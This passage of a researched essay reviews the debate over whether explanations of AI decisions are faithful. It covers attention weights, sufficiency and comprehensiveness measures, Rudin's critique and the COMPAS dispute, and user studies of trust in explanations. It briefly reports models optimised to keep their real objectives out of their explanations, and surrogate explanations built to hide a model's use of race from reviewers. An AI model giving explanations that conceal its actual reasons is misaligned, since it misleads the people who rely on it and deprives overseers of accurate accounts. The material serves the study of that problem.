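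3. They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights (1 is perfect), 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
4. They trained a whole new model to imitate the original's outputs with attention as different as possible.

The fourth test partly supported Jain and Wallace. On film reviews the new model was as accurate as the original, although its attention was considerably different. Wiegreffe and Pinter admit that this should worry anyone who hopes to find the "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. But weights of this kind, found with a somewhat stronger push away from the original, were poor guides for the simpler network, which scored only 0.700 with them. The original weights evidently carried some information about which words matter. (On one of the four datasets,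 which concerned types of anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well.)

The two sides disagreed about what an explanation has to be. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction, and assumed that a good answer would be nearly unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter allowed for several explanations of the same output, but thought a rival explanation only counts if a trained model could have produced it. They added that uniqueness doesn't matter if people only want a plausible rationale.

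Wiegreffe and Pinter seem right about uniqueness. The loan applicant's refusal has two sufficient reasons, and neither makes the other false. But this doesn't make the coloured words a faithful explanation. As *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* explains, attention weights apply to a network's internal representations, and a recurrent network may already have mixed information from many words into each of these. The representation at "was" can contain the information that the film was a waste of time. The weights exactly describe one step in the calculation, but it is a mistake to read them as weights on words. Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation. In a simpler network that doesn't mix the words, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

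Neither side's experiments settle the matter for other models. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the fourth test on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get it to produce different attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers, not from models that generate text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a discouraging result for generated text. The attention on "Do not" was the same whether a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word or used the word anyway, so a heat map would not have shown why the instruction failed.

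### Testing without an answer key

In Yona and Greenfeld's espresso task, the researchers knew what a correct map looked like because they had designed the task. For an ordinary model nobody has such a key, and if they did they would hardly need the explanation. Researchers therefore test an explanation indirectly, usually by removing the features it names and seeing what happens to the output. Shanklin and colleagues describe two popular measures of this kind. If s is the model's score for the output being explained, x is the case and R is the set of features that the explanation names, then

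sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A good explanation should have low sufficiency, meaning that the score stays about the same when only the named features are kept, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the score falls when they are removed. For the loan applicant, we can count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and "remove" a fact by replacing it with the corresponding fact about a person who has income, collateral and no default.

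| Facts named | Sufficiency (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 |
| No income, no collateral | 0 | 0 |
| No income | 1 | 0 |
| No income, default | 0 | 1 |

The first two explanations, which are the applicant's two sufficient reasons, each get the best possible score on one measure and the worst possible on the other. Neither measure is defective, because her default was enough for a refusal but removing it would not have got her the loan. The scores also depend on the replacement values. If these come from a person with income but no collateral, "no income" also gets a perfect sufficiency score, even though an applicant without income can get a loan by offering collateral.

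Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third that checks attributions against changes in the score, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They think this is to be expected, because the demand for faithfulness doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, or how to combine the results. Someone has to make these choices and defend them. When they examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in its refusal notices, which uses Baseline Shapley values, they found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices and left others open. Justifying the choices for a particular setting seems better than looking for the one correct measure. A lender should have to pass a test of sufficiency if it writes "your default was enough" and a test of comprehensiveness if it writes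 "without your default we would have approved you".

Some measures are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists one that only checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and notes that any method designed to make them add up passes trivially. For our applicant, with a refusal still counted as 1, the attributions must add up to 1, so somebody could pass by giving each of the three facts 1/3 without investigating the rule.

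Images pose a further difficulty because removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and a photograph with a blacked-out patch is unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar picture. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied two common tests. Deletion replaces the supposedly most important pixels first and measures how fast the score drops, while insertion starts from a blank image and puts those pixels back. They evaluated more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. The deletion test ranked the methods very differently depending on what replaced the pixels, such as black, blur or noise. The insertion ranking was more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything the network had trained on.

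Picard and colleagues show that the problem exists even for a linear model. If a model computes 2a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, setting a to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b looks more important. But adding the same small amount of noise to each feature changes the output twice as much for a, so a looks more important. An attribution method that multiplies weights by values therefore scores better on the first test, while one that reports the weights alone scores better on the second. For images, none of the existing replacements they tried removed the information while keeping the images realistic. They propose generating a replacement image for each model, which improves the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

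A graded notion of faithfulness also needs a minimum acceptable score. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviewed fifteen surveys of how to evaluate explanations. It identified eleven criteria, including faithfulness to the model and user satisfaction, but no threshold for an acceptable score on any of them. Without such thresholds, a researcher could show that one method scores higher than another, but not that either is good enough for a judge or a lender to use.

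### True of the model, false of the world

Scientists often want to conclude that the world works as an explanation of their model describes. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that the model's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness alone never justify this conclusion, even if both are perfect. Researchers establish accuracy by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison examines how the outcomes came about, so better scores can't justify the conclusion.

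A simple example is a model that forecasts storms flawlessly from a barometer. A faithful explanation of tonight's forecast would cite the falling needle, but nobody could prevent the storm by holding the needle still. The pneumonia model is a real example. The explanation "asthma lowers the predicted risk" was true of the model, but asthma does not protect people from pneumonia.

Some philosophers hold that a reliable enough model justifies belief even if it shares no structure with what it models. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions, such as a storm forecast, but not for claims about mechanism. They reject the strong reading of scientific explanations, that they show how a phenomenon actually works, unless there is independent evidence. Even the weak reading, that they show how the phenomenon might work, needs some outside support, such as an established theory or a possible experiment.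 Without it, a promising hypothesis can't be distinguished from a quirk of the training data.

This standard is demanding, but some fields already meet it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* describes how drug discovery researchers use importance measures to identify the parts of a genome that might be responsible for producing a protein. The researchers can then test that hypothesis in a laboratory, so they don't have to rely on the explanation alone.

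## Are after-the-fact explanations only rationalisations?

A judge deciding on bail has a risk score and perhaps an explanation of how it was produced, but she can't run experiments to check that explanation before she decides. For high-stakes decisions like hers, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes.

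### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate, a second model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. If the surrogate matched the original on every input, she reasons, nobody would need the original, because they could use the readable copy. So a surrogate for a model that people do need has to be wrong on some inputs, and she concludes that "Explanations must be wrong." A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Readers who can't tell whether their own case is among the 10% have no good reason to trust the explanation, and Rudin thinks they therefore have no good reason to trust the black box either.

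The loan rule shows how much damage a small error can do:

approve if (steady income OR collateral) AND no recent default

Suppose that the lender explains its decisions with a simpler surrogate, "approve if no recent default". The surrogate matches the lender's decisions for seven of the eight possible applicants (88%), including ours, whom both refuse because of her default. They disagree only about an applicant with no default, no income and no collateral, whom the surrogate approves and the lender refuses. If our applicant follows the explanation and waits until her default no longer counts, she will be in that position, and the lender will still refuse her.

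The lender could easily find the cases where a surrogate predicts the wrong output by comparing the two models' outputs. It is harder to notice when a surrogate gives the right output for the wrong reason, and Rudin considers this the more important misconception. Two models can agree almost perfectly and still use completely different features. Suppose a black box predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three past offences, and in one county's records everybody from a certain neighbourhood has more than three and nobody else does. A surrogate that looks only at the neighbourhood will match every prediction in the records. It is still false, but to discover this, someone has to run the original model on a case the records don't contain, such as an invented person from that neighbourhood with no offences.

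Rudin also argues that explanations leave out too much to make sense. In her example, the saliency map for why a photo might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for why it might show a flute. Researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct label, so readers never see the problem. She would prefer to call such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

### The dispute over COMPAS

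Her main example of a surrogate with the wrong features concerns COMPAS, a score used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company Northpointe computes it from 137 variables and keeps the formula secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a regression to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to see which facts about a defendant went with a higher score. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after controlling for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. For the separate score on violent crime, the figure was 77%. ProPublica's main article described this as a test that "isolated the effect of race".

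Rudin objects that the regression is a surrogate. Race helps it reproduce the scores when combined with a few other facts, but that doesn't mean COMPAS uses race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, looked for where the regression might have gone wrong and suspected age.

Northpointe's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum in which only two inputs can lower it: the defendant's age and their age at first arrest. At any given age, the lowest scores should therefore belong to people with no criminal history whose current arrest is their first. For these people the two ages are the same, so their scores should lie on a straight line when plotted against age. Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores of 100 such people and found a curve, which fell by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021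 a year after that. The curve for the violence score bent more sharply, falling by 0.205 a year before the age of 22 and 0.025 a year after 48.

A regression that can't fit this curve will predict poorly for some age groups. Because race and age are correlated in the data, part of the error may then appear as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a straight line. The published regression instead used three broad age bands, which also can't fit a steep curve among the youngest defendants.

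This is a good reason to doubt the 45% as a statement about how COMPAS works, but it doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race. Rudin and colleagues had none of the questionnaire items on work, education or drug use, and they say plainly that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. Their criticism also leaves another of ProPublica's findings standing. Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated a higher risk for violent reoffending. That figure comes from comparing scores with later arrests, so it doesn't depend on what the formula contains. (Northpointe disputes ProPublica's analysis, and Rudin and colleagues point out that a model based on age alone would be just as unfair by ProPublica's definition.)

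Rudin corrected one after-the-fact account of a black box with another, which is a little awkward for her general thesis. Her account was more careful, because it started from the documentation and made a prediction that the data could contradict. COMPAS is also an unusual black box because Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be readable if Northpointe published it, so the whole dispute came from secrecy. Someone who could run a complicated model freely would be in a much better position than ProPublica was.

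### Models simple enough to read

Rudin's alternative for predicting arrests within two years fits in four lines:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list in the Broward County data. It searches for the list that minimises

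share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The difficulty is that there are far too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically, and it found the best one in under a minute. The list makes about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS does. It also needs much less data entry. Rudin notes that if clerks make mistakes in 1% of the answers to a questionnaire with 130 items, more than half of the questionnaires will contain a mistake. (The exact figure is 73%, if the mistakes are independent.)

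She calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When data come in tables with meaningful features, she says, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. The team gained far more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data. She has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box.

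Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects. COMPAS is also fairly easy to match because experts designed it by hand, although Rudin cites other comparisons in which standard machine learning did no better at predicting reoffending. The pneumonia project is a partial counterexample, because its neural networks ranked patients much better than logistic regression did, but that was in the 1990s, and methods for building readable models have improved a lot since. The case is weaker for data that doesn't come in tables. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages with images, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that readable language models would have to be impractically large to perform as well as ordinary ones.

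Rudin suggests that the law might forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This seems easier to defend, and it would also produce the independent evidence that her argument needs.

Explanations of a readable model still have to be selective. The hospital readmission model has thousands of terms. A lender with a perfectly readable model would still send its customers a short letter, but somebody could check that letter against the model line by line.

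### The reply from idealisation

The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) calls the charge against methods like LIME the rationalisation objection. He has in mind Rudin and also Babic, Cohen and two colleagues, who had called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" the year before. He reconstructs it roughly like this:

Premise 1: The explanation is a model that works differently from the black box.

Premise 2: It is imperfectly faithful, so its predictions sometimes differ.

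Premise 3: A model with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.

Conclusion: Post-hoc explanations don't provide much understanding.

Fleisher concedes more than he needs to by accepting the first two premises, which are true of surrogates but not of a single statement such as "your default was enough for a refusal". Rudin's argument that a faithful explanation would replace the original doesn't apply to such a statement either, because a bank couldn't make all its lending decisions with it.

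He disputes the third premise, arguing that scientists learn a great deal from models with both faults. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this makes almost no difference to the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by modelling the sharing as a repeated game between two players. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which is far from true of bats, but it helps to isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations.

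Fleisher thinks that LIME's falsehoods serve the same purpose. They make the explanation simple enough to understand, mark some features as unimportant by setting them to zero, and focus on the small changes that a person is most likely to be able to make. He argues that a simplified and slightly inaccurate explanation can in principle improve someone's understanding, not that today's methods usually succeed. That seems right, and it is enough to defeat the general objection. Barez and colleagues accept this point even though they are critics. They want an explanation to identify the causally important factors, without describing every calculation.

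### When an idealisation fails

But some idealisations are bad. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that saved computing time by assuming that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while deposits from farms travelled much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. Like the gas law, the model contained a convenient falsehood, but this one affected the answer to the question people were asking.

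Sullivan borrows the philosopher Michael Strevens's standard that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference. She proposes several ways to test whether an explanation of a model meets this standard. One requires the explanation to give the same output as the model for every input. The surrogate "approve if no recent default" fails this test because its output differs from the model's for one applicant in eight. Another test, which she calls elimination, removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the decision stays the same. She knew of no experiment that applied this test, though it is very close to the sufficiency measure that researchers already use.

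A letter that mentions only the applicant's default passes the elimination test, because the default was enough for the refusal. The letter doesn't tell her how to get a loan, but Sullivan's framework can account for this shortcoming because it starts from the explanation's purpose.

She also asks whether the reader knows where the falsehoods are. The gas law works well largely because its users know enough physics to see what it leaves out and when it will fail, so at high pressure they use a different equation. Most people who receive an explanation of an AI decision lack comparable knowledge. Fleisher suggests that a competent user will recognise a feature set to zero as a deliberate simplification. This is plausible for a developer looking at a greyed-out patch of a photo, but much less so for an applicant who sees a zero next to "collateral" or gets a letter that doesn't mention it.

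So an omission can be a good idealisation even if nobody tells the reader about it, but only if it doesn't affect what she will do with the explanation. Otherwise, somebody has to tell her.

Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all risk failing as idealisations. Her analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't estimate how often they fail. One of her remedies is to use several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. She admits that nobody has a rule for combining the results and that several explanations at once may confuse people, so this might suit only engineers auditing a model. She also suggests, as in her earlier work with Philippe Verreault-Julien, that lenders should present advice on how to get a loan as a recommendation, so that applicants don't mistake it for the reason they were refused.

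Leonelli also objects to surrogates because a tiny change in the input can produce a dramatically different explanation even when the output stays the same. He considers this an unavoidable result of approximating a complicated function with a simple one. It is a serious problem if the model really does treat the two cases alike. But sometimes the explanation should change, for example if our applicant found a steady job and her default became the only reason for the refusal.

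### Defences from medicine and science

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can help a doctor without replicating the model's reasoning. It may help her predict how the system will respond to a different patient, or judge when to overrule it. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency masks than with the black box alone. This improvement is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the masks were faithful to the model's reasoning.

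They also argue that an explanation can help a doctor justify her own decision, especially if she knows how reliable the system is and how its makers tested it. In a footnote they describe a manager who turns down a proposal for lack of money, when his real worry is what it would do to his own job. Lack of money is still a good reason to turn it down, but as Hatherley and colleagues point out, an employee who finds the money will be turned down again. The loan applicant is in almost exactly the same position, which limits this defence of after-the-fact explanations. A good reason that wasn't the model's may help a doctor who wants support for a diagnosis, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on it.

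The lead author, Hatherley, is less optimistic in another paper, *Data over dialogue* (2025), which examines whether AI will make medicine more humane. Hatherley says there that the aims of post-hoc methods are often under-specified and that the methods can't yet overcome the problem of opacity.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* argues that an explanation can contribute to scientific knowledge while being only approximately true, as long as researchers state its limits and test what it suggests. Its example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreas tissue. Researchers usually focus on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model relied more on other cells and on nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances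 directly and found that, after allowing for age, sex and body mass, islets in people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

The explanations were clearly valuable here because they showed the researchers where to look, though even a rather unfaithful explanation could have done that. The evidence for the finding came from the measurements. These establish an association, so the suggestion that the fat cells affect the islets still needs testing. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* acknowledges that it relies on this single case and gives no measurable standard for how approximate an explanation may be.

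It also argues, against Rudin, that if we accept a readable model, which only approximates the world, we should not reject an explanation for only approximating a model. This is a fair point for a scientist who is interested in the world. For a defendant or a borrower, though, the difference is that the readable model is what made the decision, however badly it describes the world.

### People make up reasons too

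Both defences rely on a comparison with people, and Lipton had already remarked that people may decide and explain through separate processes. The usual evidence for this comes from two sets of experiments.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) reviewed studies in which experimenters knew what had influenced people and then asked them about it. In one of their own studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another study, people memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs roughly doubled the chance that people gave the associated answer,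 in this case Tide, but they explained their answer with reasons such as Tide being the best-known brand.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. They explain a choice using shared ideas about what usually influences such choices, and an observer who has only heard about the situation tends to give the same reasons. If so, people sometimes explain themselves much as the Frogger program did, by producing the kind of thing that a person would say. Nisbett and Wilson thought that the shared ideas still give the right answer when the real cause is obvious and plausible.

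In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photo and asked for the reasons, but for three pairs the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photo instead. People noticed no more than 26% of these swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers found no differences between these explanations and those for genuine choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

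A person who praises the earrings on a face she rejected can't be reporting why she chose the other one. These were quick choices with nothing at stake, so it would be rash to conclude that people are equally mistaken about why they changed jobs or refused a loan. But the experiment's design is useful because it changes what is supposed to be explained and checks whether the explanation changes too. Here people gave explanations that fit the photo in their hand rather than the choice they had made.

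A post-hoc explanation can be crude or selective and still depend on the decision it explains, and calling it a mere rationalisation is then too harsh. Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed when researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, so calling those maps rationalisations seems fair. A counterfactual explanation found by rerunning the model will change if the model's behaviour changes at the points tested. LIME falls in between because it fits a surrogate to the original model's outputs but may fit them badly.

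### Is there a double standard?

Hatherley and colleagues note that human explanations are often biased and encourage overconfidence, yet doctors rely on them in high-stakes decisions. They see no reason to hold post-hoc explanations of AI outputs to a higher standard. Taken alone, this argument could equally support the conclusion that people trust each other's explanations too much. American credit law already requires lenders to give their actual reasons, whether a clerk or a program made the decision.

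Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard. Their discussion is about the reasoning text of language models, but the reasons apply more widely.

Their first point is that people's explanations in critical fields face cross-examination against documents and other direct evidence, while users often take a model's reasoning at face value. This describes current practice, and it is a better reason to check models than to distrust them. In one respect models are much easier to cross-examine, because a lender can run its model on the same applicant as often as it likes and change one fact each time. Nisbett and Wilson needed dozens of shoppers to detect the effect of position on which stockings they chose, because nobody can choose again with no memory of the first time.

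The second reason is that developers can optimise a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its real objectives out of its explanations, whereas people aren't normally trained to separate what they say from what they think. Many people do learn at work to give acceptable reasons in place of real ones, but a bank clerk who does this affects only the customers they serve, while a model that does it may write to every customer the bank has.

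Their third reason is that we have no right to inspect people's thoughts as we please, but we may inspect a model's internal calculations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* notes the same difference but concludes, more optimistically, that explanations of models could become more rigorous than those of human experts. The two positions are compatible, because it is reasonable to demand more where more is possible, and an explanation that meets the higher standard deserves more trust than a person's word. Barez and colleagues admit that the detailed methods for inspecting large language models are resource-intensive and scale poorly, so for those systems the standard is partly an aspiration. A lender can easily rerun a credit model that has a few dozen features with some of the facts changed, so it has little excuse for sending a letter that it hasn't checked in this way.

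## What explanations do to their readers' judgement

A lender can rerun its model to check an explanation, but most people can only read the explanation and decide whether to accept the AI's output. Researchers hoped that explanations would improve these decisions, because a bad reason can reveal a bad output, as the asthma rule did. To test this, an experiment has to measure how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. If an explanation raises both rates equally, people agree with the AI more often but are no better at telling when it is right.

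### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, which involved telling deceptive hotel reviews from genuine ones, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, and they would have done better still by leaving the decision to the AI.

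Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 participants judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Some participants saw only its recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually the words that LIME had identified as most important. For the law school questions, the researchers wrote short justifications themselves because they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones.

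On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence raised this to 89%, higher than people or the AI achieved alone, but when an explanation of the AI's answer was added, accuracy was 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

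For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help. They also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to rely on the AI less. This suggests that explanations do the most harm where people can't easily judge the output themselves, which is also where they most need help.

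### Empty reasons and missing ones

If explanations make people agree with wrong advice, the content of an explanation may hardly matter. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When she had only a few pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

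Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a mock-up diet app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones, and one saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

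Only two people in the group without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the group with empty explanations and all ten in the group with real ones. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

These groups are tiny, and the supposedly empty explanations had some content. One included a promise of "the best result with the recommendation", which is a reason to choose the salad if it is true. The four people in that group who chose it said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this promise and not to the mere presence of a "because".

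Other experiments also suggest that the content of explanations matters. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. People who saw plausible but bogus explanations followed the AI less often than people who saw none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate it actually was. A faithful explanation could therefore make people distrust an accurate model if the model relies on features that mean little to them.

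Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, used readers' expectations to mislead them. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

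They also built three surrogate models, each of which used different facts from the first model but matched at least 97% of its predictions. They showed 41 of the students either the first model itself or one of the surrogates as its explanation, and asked whether they trusted the first model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Students who would trust the model |
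|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | No | No | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 88% |

The surrogates could leave out race because other facts about a defendant are correlated with it. The students reacted sensibly to what they read. They had been warned that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but they could not have learned from this that the model used race. With only about ten students per version, the percentages are rough, though the gap between 10% and 70% is too large to dismiss.

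Six other students could explore the model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. The sample is very small, but the result supports Miller's view that explanations work better as conversations where the listener can ask questions. It also shows why a fixed explanation is risky when the explainer's interests conflict with the reader's.

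### Rationales, sources and contradictions

Language models usually add a rationale to an answer without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how this affects people who don't know the answer. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared response from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response gave an answer, either alone or with a rationale, links to three sources, or both.

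Kim and colleagues produced these rationales, which they call explanations, by giving ChatGPT an answer, right or wrong, and asking why it was correct. The rationales give reasons for thinking the answer is correct but don't describe how a model reached it.

| What came with the answer | People who agreed with a right answer | People who agreed with a wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
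| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Rationale and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without a rationale, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding a rationale increased agreement with both. On a seven-point scale, people rated the justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so they apparently couldn't tell a good justification from a bad one. The rationale also made them less curious. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer was 65.3% without a rationale and 27.6% with one.

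Sources were more useful, since they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. This is surprising given that 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people got the question right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they didn't. Part of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open sources. Even 37.0% is low, given that the sources were mostly accurate and relevant.

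Three of the twelve rationales for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory rationale and 83.3% of those that came with a consistent one. Only three questions had contradictory rationales, so the difference may be partly due to the questions themselves. But the 69.7% agreement is still worrying, because noticing the contradictions took no expertise.

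### Arguments for and against an answer

One possible remedy is to show people the case against an answer as well. Bansal and colleagues tried this by highlighting words that supported the AI's second choice, in some versions only when the AI wasn't confident in its first. People then agreed with the AI less often in the doubtful cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. To benefit, they had to disagree with the AI when it was wrong and also find the right answer themselves.

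Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the idea with language models. They recruited 125 high school graduates and showed each of them eight hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, had answered half of each person's problems wrongly. Participants had to say whether each answer was right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each group of 25 saw one of the following:

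- the answer alone
- the answer and R1's full chain of thought
- the answer and a summary of that chain, written by another model
- the answer and a one-sided rationale, written by a third model that the researchers told to explain why the answer was correct
- the answer and arguments both for and against it, written by the same third model

| What people saw | Answers they judged right | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Accuracy | "False trust" |
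|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Chain of thought | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided rationale | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that chains of thought and one-sided rationales make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference. The one-sided rationale raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but much more for right ones. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and made no difference to wrong ones. People who read it were just as accurate as people who read arguments for and against.

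They also say that arguments for and against were the only format that led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. But the summary also did this, by a smaller margin.

The claim about "false trust" has a similar problem. Palod and colleagues define it as the share of the answers a person judged right that were actually wrong. It was 47.3% when people saw only the answer, and every kind of explanation reduced it, but Palod and colleagues say that chains of thought and rationales significantly increased it. They acknowledge the reduction in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge couldn't judge a bare answer. That is plausible, because someone who accepted answers at random would score 50%. Still, these explanations left people better informed than no explanation did.

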